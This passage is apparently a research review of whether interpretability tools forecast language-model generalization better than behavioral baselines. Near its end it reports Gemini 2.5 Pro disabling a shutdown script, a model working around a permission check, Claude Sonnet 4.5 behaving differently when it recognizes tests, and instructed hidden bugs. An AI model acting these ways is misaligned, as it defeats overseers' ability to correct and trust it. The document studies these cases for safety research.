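| Names: in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Cities: prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities: both worked examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions: misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
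| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten changes, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Confidence did clearly better on the longer Harry Potter passages and nearly as well on the reworded ones and on cities in another language. It also scored slightly higher on unaltered exam questions, 0.810 against 0.785. Huang and colleagues think this is because the exam questions cover many subjects and share only their multiple-choice format, so the known algorithm describes little of what the model does.

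It is hard to choose the best version of the confidence measure before seeing the results. On the longer Harry Potter passages, the four versions scored between 0.592 and 0.931. The highest-scoring version, which counts only the tokens that state the answer, scored 0.491 on the reworded prompts, no better than chance.

Another test on cities varied the size of the change. The prompt began with two worked examples from the same country, and the model then had to name the country of a city elsewhere.

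| Country in both examples | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

Looking inside the model gave no advantage when the examples came from Vietnam. The advantage appeared as the model's accuracy fell, because confidence became less informative but counterfactual simulation did not. We would expect this pattern if causal variables extrapolate better than outputs, but the result comes from one task and one model.

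The conditions favored the internal methods in some ways. Earlier research had proposed an algorithm for each task. Huang and colleagues chose changes that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy but left the task the same, so the old algorithm would still have given the right answer. Their results provide little evidence about prompts that call for a different algorithm.

They also tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but errors are usually rarer. If 4% of answers are wrong, and a method flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, only a quarter of the flagged answers will be wrong.

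### Attention patterns that forecast a rule

Counterfactual simulation requires running the model on each new prompt. Li and colleagues used only familiar strings to forecast which rule each of their 270 bracket networks would follow on withheld strings. They checked whether each head's attention from the end of the string depends on violations, which are positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far. They call a head hierarchical if its attention separates violations from other positions on at least 80% of the strings that contain both.

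Nearly all such heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend to the violations. Sign-matching heads attend to the violations only when the last position is itself a violation, and otherwise attend to the non-violations.

| String | Opening minus closing | Violation-detecting head attends to | Sign-matching head attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | 3rd and 4th | 3rd and 4th |
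| `())(((` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 3rd | All but the 3rd |
| `())(` (withheld) | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 3rd | All but the 3rd |

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the withheld strings, as the nested rule requires. However, 32% of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no hierarchical head, so the forecast missed them.

None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nested rule. But 18 of them followed a rule that the experiment had not been designed around, accepting a withheld string if it began with an opening bracket. They could not have used this rule on familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the unacceptable ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a circuit left over from early training, which the networks suppress only on familiar strings. The missing heads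 were a reason to expect, correctly, that these networks would not follow the nested rule, but one could not predict from them what the networks would do instead.

Li and colleagues then compared forecasts from the heads with forecasts from a method that uses no internal evidence. That method predicts the rule from three training settings: the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They fitted each method on some networks and tested it on others.

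| Basis of the forecast | AUC-ROC, settings seen before | AUC-ROC, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical head present | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Forecasts were more accurate without internal evidence when the forecaster had already seen networks trained with the same settings. For a new combination of depth and weight decay, the training settings were almost useless, but the heads still helped. The general statistics, such as how much attention falls on the end of the string, don't involve violations, yet they did at least as well as the heads. The internal evidence therefore carried over to new settings, but knowing what the heads track did not make the forecasts more accurate.

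A second experiment used 79 small language models trained to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, because these are the same word in the training sentences. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first auxiliary is "doesn't" but the main clause's is "does". Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that attend to the main clause's auxiliary just before the question begins. By their figures, about 45 of the 59 models with such a head mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one. Having such a head is useful evidence of which rule a model will follow, but it is a much weaker predictor than the internal evidence in the bracket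 networks.

### Forecasting without causing

Li and colleagues also tested whether the heads cause the behavior they predict. They ablated attention in the bracket networks by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This weakened the nested rule on withheld strings in networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but strengthened it in networks with sign-matching heads. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore predicted that a network would follow the nested rule, even though the heads themselves weakened it. Ablating one head at a time had similar but weaker effects. In the question-forming models, ablating the relevant heads changed almost nothing.

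The reversal appears when Li and colleagues classify the heads by what they do on the withheld strings. But a forecaster can classify them only by what they do on familiar strings, and when the heads are sorted that way, ablating either type tended to weaken the nested rule. Part of the reason may be that a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to attending to violations when given the withheld strings. A correct description of what such a head does on familiar strings would have been wrong for the withheld ones, even though the head's presence still helped forecast the network's answers.

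The effect of ablating attention on familiar strings was also a poor guide to its effect on new ones, with a correlation of only 0.24. Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by just 0.6% on average, which left little variation to correlate. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup circuits that compensate for the damage on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. A researcher who saw no harm from an ablation on familiar inputs could therefore wrongly conclude that the component doesn't matter.

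These results weaken the claim that internal evidence extrapolates because it identifies causes. A component can forecast behavior without helping to produce it, perhaps because it is a by-product of learning the same rule. Conversely, Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it then answers correctly.

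Causal evidence still has an advantage when there is only one network to study. Li and colleagues could show that hierarchical heads are a good sign because they had many networks and could check what each did on the withheld strings. Relying on that sign in another network means generalizing from the networks they studied, the kind of inference both sides must make under the parity objection. Huang and colleagues worked within a single model and used interventions to find which activations to watch. On names in Chinese, a probe trained on those activations scored 0.806, against 0.541 for one trained on the rest of the activations at the same place. But when they reworded the names task, the probe on the remaining activations did better, scoring 0.749 against 0.665.

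*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* sets aside detailed mechanisms for this purpose and looks for network-wide measurements that work like medical biomarkers. Doctors can use a biomarker for prognosis even if it doesn't cause the disease, but it may be a poor target for treatment, as extra heartbeats were in the CAST trial. Likewise, removing the sign-matching heads to stop a network from following the nested rule would have made it follow the rule more closely.

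### A failure predicted from a counting mechanism

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used a mechanism to predict a specific failure and then produced it. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to learn how many characters each one contains. It adds up the characters since the last line break, compares the total with the width of earlier lines, and estimates whether the next word will fit. In one example, the lines hold 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

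Some of the attention heads involved find the start of a line by attending back to the previous line break. Gurnee and colleagues examined these heads on a wider range of text and found that, in listings of code changes, the heads sometimes attended to the characters "@@" instead. "@@" is a delimiter in these listings, so it can be a sensible place to start counting. This suggested that "@@" would also draw the heads' attention away from the line break in ordinary prose, where it means nothing.

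They inserted it into the passage about aluminum without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it as predicted, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. The same trick misled the model when the prompt explicitly asked it to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried 180 other pairs to test whether any unusual characters would have the same effect. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely next token. A few pairs, mostly ones found in code, disrupted the prediction substantially. Pairs that received more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more, so the mechanism helped explain the size of the effect as well as the original failure.

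This is good evidence that the account of the heads is right, but weaker evidence that it was needed to find the failure. A tester with no access to the internals could have tried the same 180 pairs and found several that worked. Knowing the mechanism shortened the search, but the researchers thought of "@@" only after watching the heads on new kinds of text, so the prediction combined a known mechanism with broader data about it.

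### Estimating the accuracy of vision models

*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a vision transformer's overall accuracy on a new kind of image, not its answer to any one image. Vision transformers process pieces of an image much as language models process tokens. A developer who has new images but no labels for them might want such a forecast to choose among models or to monitor one already in use.

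To choose among models, Peng and colleagues compute a score called Dependency Depth Bias from each model's circuit. They report that it tracks accuracy on new images 13.4% better, on average, than existing estimates. In some of their tests, they train models on one of four image styles (photos, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and test them on each of the other three, which gives twelve combinations. The table averages the results for these combinations, which are reported in the supplement to *Inside-Out*. The middle column shows how much of the variation in accuracy between models each score explains, and the last shows how well it ranks the models, with 1 being perfect in both.

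| Score | Variation explained | Ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the familiar style | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Average confidence | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Circuit score, "deep" version | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Circuit score, "out" version | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The circuit scores are clearly better at estimating how accurate a model will be. But a developer who only wants to pick the best model needs the ranking, and accuracy on familiar images predicts the ranking about as well. For models trained on paintings and tested on photos, accuracy on familiar images explained more of the variation than the better circuit score did (0.976 against 0.957).

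Accuracy on the familiar style may seem to predict accuracy on new styles so well partly because the models are very unequal. On the style they were trained on, models that started from random weights averaged 48%, while those first trained on a large set of labeled images averaged 97%. Almost any sensible score can separate these two groups. Choosing among the good models is harder. Models that started from OpenAI's CLIP, an earlier image model, averaged 92% on the familiar style, lower than the labeled-image group's 97%. On new styles, they averaged 70% and the labeled-image group 68%, so choosing by familiar accuracy would have favored the group that did slightly worse on new styles.

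For monitoring a single model, Peng and colleagues compare its circuit on familiar images with its circuit on new ones. If e₁ and e₂ list the strengths of the model's connections on the two sets of images, one version of their Circuit Shift Score is

d = 1 − (e₁·e₂)/(‖e₁‖‖e₂‖)

Suppose three connections have strengths (3, 4, 0) on familiar images and (3, 0, 4) on new ones. The score is then 1 − 9/25 = 0.64, a large shift. Peng and colleagues report an average improvement of 34.1% over existing estimates in this setting. The improvement may be larger here partly because a single model's accuracy on familiar images is the same whatever new images it is tested on, so it can't predict which new images the model will handle better.

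*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for 48 image models. A model scores high if its circuit for each category, such as "dog", stays similar across styles and differs from its circuits for other categories. On the same collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ranking the models by this score gave a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on new styles, compared with 0.58 for the best method based on similar activations. The models differ from those in *Inside-Out*, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but accuracy on familiar data also averaged 0.88 there and would be a harder baseline to beat than similar activations. Banerjee and colleagues prove that their ranking becomes correct as they sample more styles, but the proof assumes that models with higher accuracy on new styles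 also have higher circuit scores. They support this assumption with experiments but don't derive it.

### How strong the rivals were

| Study | Rival without internal evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The model's confidence in its answer | Internal evidence better on most changes |
| Li and colleagues | Training settings | Rival better on known settings, near chance on new ones |
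| Gurnee and colleagues | 180 other character pairs | A few of these also caused the failure |
| Peng and colleagues | Familiar accuracy and confidence | Internal evidence better at estimating accuracy, about level at ranking |

Confidence is a reasonable baseline, but it comes from a single run of the model, while counterfactual simulation needs many additional runs for each new prompt. With the same computation, a tester could ask the question in several ways and check whether the answers agree, or train a classifier on the text of prompts and answers. Either might have narrowed the gap with counterfactual simulation, especially on the price task, where changing the currency sign should not change the answer.

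The comparison also left out some of the behavioral evidence available from the bracket networks. Each network outputs a probability, so two networks that accept the same familiar strings may do so with different degrees of certainty. A tester could have looked for patterns in those probabilities that separate the two rules. Nobody knows whether the probabilities would have predicted generalization better than the attention heads did, but they are behavioral evidence and should have been included in the comparison, since training settings are not a substitute for them.

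*Circuit Condensation* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. It describes a method that uses further training to concentrate a behavior into a smaller circuit, then uses that circuit to predict the full model's errors. The median AUC-ROC was 0.894, a large improvement over 0.645 for a circuit of the same size from the original model. However, the gap between the full model's own output scores for the right and wrong options would predict these errors perfectly, because an error in these tests means that the model gave a wrong option a higher score than the right one.

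## Internal evidence against plain reading of outputs in language models in use

A capable reader would be a stronger baseline than the model's confidence or its training settings. Such a reader predicts from what a model wrote what it would have written if the prompt had been different. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave this task to AI agents. Some saw only the conversation, while others could also use tools that read the model's activations. The tools did not improve the agents' predictions.

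### A contest over edited prompts

In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain animation code containing a function with two parameters, named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. If max is 10 and min is 2, the result is a whole number from 2 to 11, so it can exceed max. Gemma wrongly treated max as the upper limit in 26 of 30 responses. The error appeared in 1 of 30 responses when the parameters were named "a" and "b", and in about 57% when they were named "upper" and "lower".

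Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE that finds and investigates such behavior automatically:

1. Run a model 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses, flag unexpected behavior and write a yes/no question that defines it.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to test what causes the behavior, running the model 30 times on each version.
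4. Have a judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and drop the weak cases.

The experiments yield claims that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15. The false claims are plausible, because the agent chose to test each one. Karvonen and colleagues discarded vague, unrepeatable and confounded cases, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

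A forecaster was then given the conversation, the behavior, the behavior's usual rate and the proposed edit, and it estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some forecasters could also make up to five calls to one of three tools. The first tool, an activation oracle, is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, writes a description of the activations at a chosen token. The third, a sparse autoencoder, lists the most active features at a chosen token with their labels. The table gives AUC-ROC scores for the claims about Gemma.

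| Forecaster | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

Opus and GPT-5.5 did about as well with the tools as without them, while Gemini did clearly worse with two of the tools. The tools did not help with Qwen3-8B either. Allowing more calls, restoring the discarded claims and having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions made no difference.

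The forecasters drew on more than Gemma's outputs, because they are language models themselves and presumably have a good deal of background knowledge about the mistakes such models make. But every forecaster had that background, so the comparison is still a fair test of what the tools add.

### Why the tools did not help

The tools sometimes provided useful evidence. On the animation code, the natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the forecaster see that the names were the cause.

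In another case the internal evidence was misleading. A user asked about the goals that people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool, and Gemma had copied it. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers. The forecaster concluded that the default didn't matter and lowered its probability that changing it would have an effect from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing it eliminated the behavior.

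Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims in which the edit changed Gemma's behavior. The autoencoder's descriptions almost always included both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but they included an explicit causal link between the two in only three cases. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of these claims and 30% of the false claims. Adding those clues to the forecast based on the conversation raised its AUC-ROC by only 0.001, so they were mostly redundant with what a reader could already see.

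The descriptions also made forecasters more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. For Opus, this lowered accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that had none.

Like probes, these tools may show only what information the activations contain. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that predicting the effect of an edit may require access to the weights or to circuits. Alternatively, the activations may contain the answer but current tools fail to extract it, or the forecasters may need better guidance in using the tools.

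CHIVE did not allow forecasters to intervene on the activations, because that would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Its results therefore count against tools that only read activations. They don't test whether interventions provide evidence that ordinary inputs cannot, and none of the forecasters had a circuit to work from.

A further experiment suggests that a model can learn to predict behavior in new experiments from a record of past behavior. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the results of earlier experiments on itself, and it then predicted the results of new ones about as well as Opus 4.8 did, even for prompts from a different source. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same record, predicted Qwen's behavior just as well, so Qwen apparently had no advantage in predicting itself.

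### Harder cases than CHIVE

In a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the result may not carry over to the cases that matter most. Anyone who can run Gemma can test an edited prompt without a tool to predict the answer, whereas developers use these tools mainly when they have no such test. Also, most behaviors in CHIVE are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer representation for the tools to find.

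Developers also often use the tools to say what a model believed rather than what it would have done under other conditions. Anthropic makes such claims in its system cards, which describe its testing of new models. One claim was that a model saw its workaround for a permission check as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it seen the workaround as illegitimate. That condition is a prediction about an untested situation, much like the claims in CHIVE.

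They advise treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive until experiments confirm them. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's output with what a reader could learn from the conversation alone. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much the tool added.

Samuel Marks, who supervised the project, expects internal tools to be most useful where behavioral tests are hardest to build. In a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (2026), he gives the example of a model that refrains from seriously harming someone because it recognizes that it is being tested. A more realistic test would be the obvious check, but it is hard to stage a convincing opportunity to kill someone. His other example is an answer whose flaws the model represents internally but people don't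 notice because they are too subtle. He had still thought the tools might plausibly help in CHIVE, and he lowered his opinion of them when they didn't.

In cases like these, the lack of a behavioral check also makes it hard to tell whether the internal tools are right. CHIVE is useful because its questions resemble the real ones but have answers that researchers can measure.

### Feature probes against ordinary probes

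If the features of sparse autoencoders match meaningful concepts, a probe that uses a few of them might carry over to new inputs better than an ordinary probe, which can use any direction in the activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes/no tasks, mostly with Google's Gemma 2 9B. Both kinds of probe read activations, so the comparison tests whether splitting activations into features helps, not whether looking inside the model does.

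For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues used held-out examples to choose the best of five ordinary methods. They then added feature probes to the options and chose again. They chose a feature probe for 14 tasks, but average performance on fresh examples fell slightly. Feature probes also gave no overall advantage when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled.

Researchers changed the test inputs on eight tasks, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary probes generally did better. On the task of detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, a single feature had an AUC-ROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. The feature was labeled "mentions of living rooms", yet the French phrase did not activate it at all. A reader of the label would have expected the feature to work in French, and the English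 results gave no sign that it would not.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether the probes had failed because they used irrelevant features. Removing features whose labels seemed unrelated to the task raised the score by 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the loss from changing the inputs, so most of the failure came from the relevant features themselves.

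Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for feature probes. That work combined information from every token in a prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they gave feature probes information from every token, these probes beat ordinary ones on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use every token too, so the apparent advantage had come largely from a weak baseline.

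### Asking the model about its answer

Behavioral methods can also improve with more effort. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, predicted whether a model had answered correctly by asking it roughly 50 follow-up questions, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?" They trained a simple classifier on the probability of "yes" for each question, along with the model's confidence before and after answering. The method needs no access to activations.

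The table shows AUC-ROC scores for predictors trained on one collection of questions and tested on another. The model was Llama 3 70B.

| Questions for training and testing | Probe on activations | Agreement among ten sampled answers | One question about confidence | All follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, then Natural Questions | 0.490 | 0.833 | 0.798 | 0.896 |
| Natural Questions, then SQuAD | 0.497 | 0.753 | 0.782 | 0.793 |

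The activation probe did no better than chance on the new collection. In the second row, though, a single question about confidence did almost as well as all the follow-up questions together, so the extra questions helped much less there.

The internal method could have been stronger. It was one simple probe on the last token, trained on one collection of questions, while probes for truth have transferred better after training on varied data. The probe also took thousands of numbers per answer as input, which makes it easier to pick up patterns specific to one dataset. The results show that a careful behavioral method can transfer better than a basic internal one.

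The follow-up method also worked across model sizes. A classifier trained on Llama's 8-billion-weight model scored 0.830 on the 70-billion-weight model. The meaning of a question such as "Is your answer correct?" does not depend on the size of the model, but the two models' activations have different lengths, so Sam and colleagues could not run the same test with activations.

Huang and colleagues' method of inserting activations into familiar prompts also predicted correct answers well, usually better than the model's confidence did. The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing their scores would not show which method is better.

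Amodei's doubts about questioning a deceptive model apply to follow-up questions too. Sam and colleagues tested a mild version of this by instructing GPT-4o mini to put hidden bugs in its code. Their classifier distinguished the instructed copies from normal ones with 100% accuracy. However, a model that had learned to deceive, rather than one following an instruction to write bugs, might also disguise its answers to the follow-up questions.

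### Raising a hypothesis and supporting a claim

These mostly negative results concern tools that researchers used to support a prediction, but the same tools may still be useful for suggesting what to investigate. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) called sparse autoencoders "actually pretty great" for generating unexpected hypotheses about a model. He said that ordinary probes and steering do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

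Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, studied a dataset for distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's. They found a feature that could do this with an AUC-ROC of 0.82 but was active mainly on punctuation. This led them to count how the texts ended, and they found that ChatGPT's were more likely to end with a period and people's with a space. Because they counted the endings directly, this finding doesn't depend on whether the feature is reliable. They later found that an ordinary probe could have led them to it too.

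A tool that generates hypotheses can therefore be wrong often and still save time, as long as someone checks the hypotheses. When a claim is about a situation nobody can test, researchers have to rely on the tool, so they need to know how often similar claims have been right elsewhere.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tools add much even for raising hypotheses when the behavior is already known. They took four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had helped explain a model's behavior. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt because its training data contained translated prompts paired with untranslated replies. They described each behavior to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without giving the cause, and asked for five guesses. In every case, both models named the right cause in their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

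The researchers who wrote these descriptions knew the causes, which may have influenced their wording. The models also made several guesses each time, and someone would still have to find out which was correct. But if a model can list the plausible causes, the harder problem is choosing between them, which CHIVE tests.

Internal tools have done better when investigators don't know which behavior to look for, as in auditing games like the planted-flaw exercise that Amodei cited. Karvonen and colleagues report that all three kinds of tool they tested had helped in such games, including some from 2026. In one game, a model had to keep a word secret, and investigators could look for concepts that were active just before its reply but appeared nowhere in the conversation.

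This works because narrow training leaves unusual content in the activations. In CHIVE, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing stands out in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues also note that results from auditing games can vary a lot with how researchers trained the flaw into the model. The games are therefore good evidence that the tools can reveal a planted secret, but weaker evidence about behavior that arises during normal training.

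### How developers weigh the evidence

Google DeepMind's interpretability team drew on results like these in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), which recommends trying the simplest methods first, including those that use no internal evidence, and judging every method on a task with a measurable result. The team had expected probes built from interpretable features to carry over better to new inputs, but reports that they mostly did not.

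It gives an example in which reading the outputs was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a setting where it would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the team stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. The edited prompt tested the explanation directly, and the team saw no need to examine the activations.

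The same statement praises a case in which outputs were misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts that described a test with those on prompts that described a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behavior then rose from 0% to about 8%.

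This is one of the best practical arguments for internal evidence, because the intervention revealed behavior that the original tests had missed. It is weaker evidence about how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use, because the intervention only partly removed the model's recognition of tests and steering can have other effects. Nobody had separately measured the true rate to compare it with the 8%.

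In Anthropic's priorities update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey raised the concern that written reasoning may become less informative. CHIVE offers some support for this concern. Forecasters who saw only the conversation scored 0.87 when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning and 0.81 when it did not. Part of the strength of behavioral evidence may therefore come from reasoning that future models will not write down.

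Written reasoning can already be misleading. Qwen3-8B was asked to write a story about two television shows of its choice from a list of 14. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and it wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. But when the show was moved from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The internal tools did not improve predictions for the reasoning version of the model either, so if models stopped producing readable reasoning, the need for better tools would grow, but the current ones would not become more accurate.

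The same problem arises when a developer has to judge whether its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is widespread and undetected. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training and an assessment of the current models. Each requires extrapolation. The report acknowledges that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

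The evaluation organization METR examined this argument in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

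Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. After reading examples in the internal version that were missing from the public one, the reviewers thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

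Their reason for thinking the risk is low is little evidence of what the models would do if they were more capable, so it will weaken as capabilities grow, even if every behavioral test and activation reading gives the same result.
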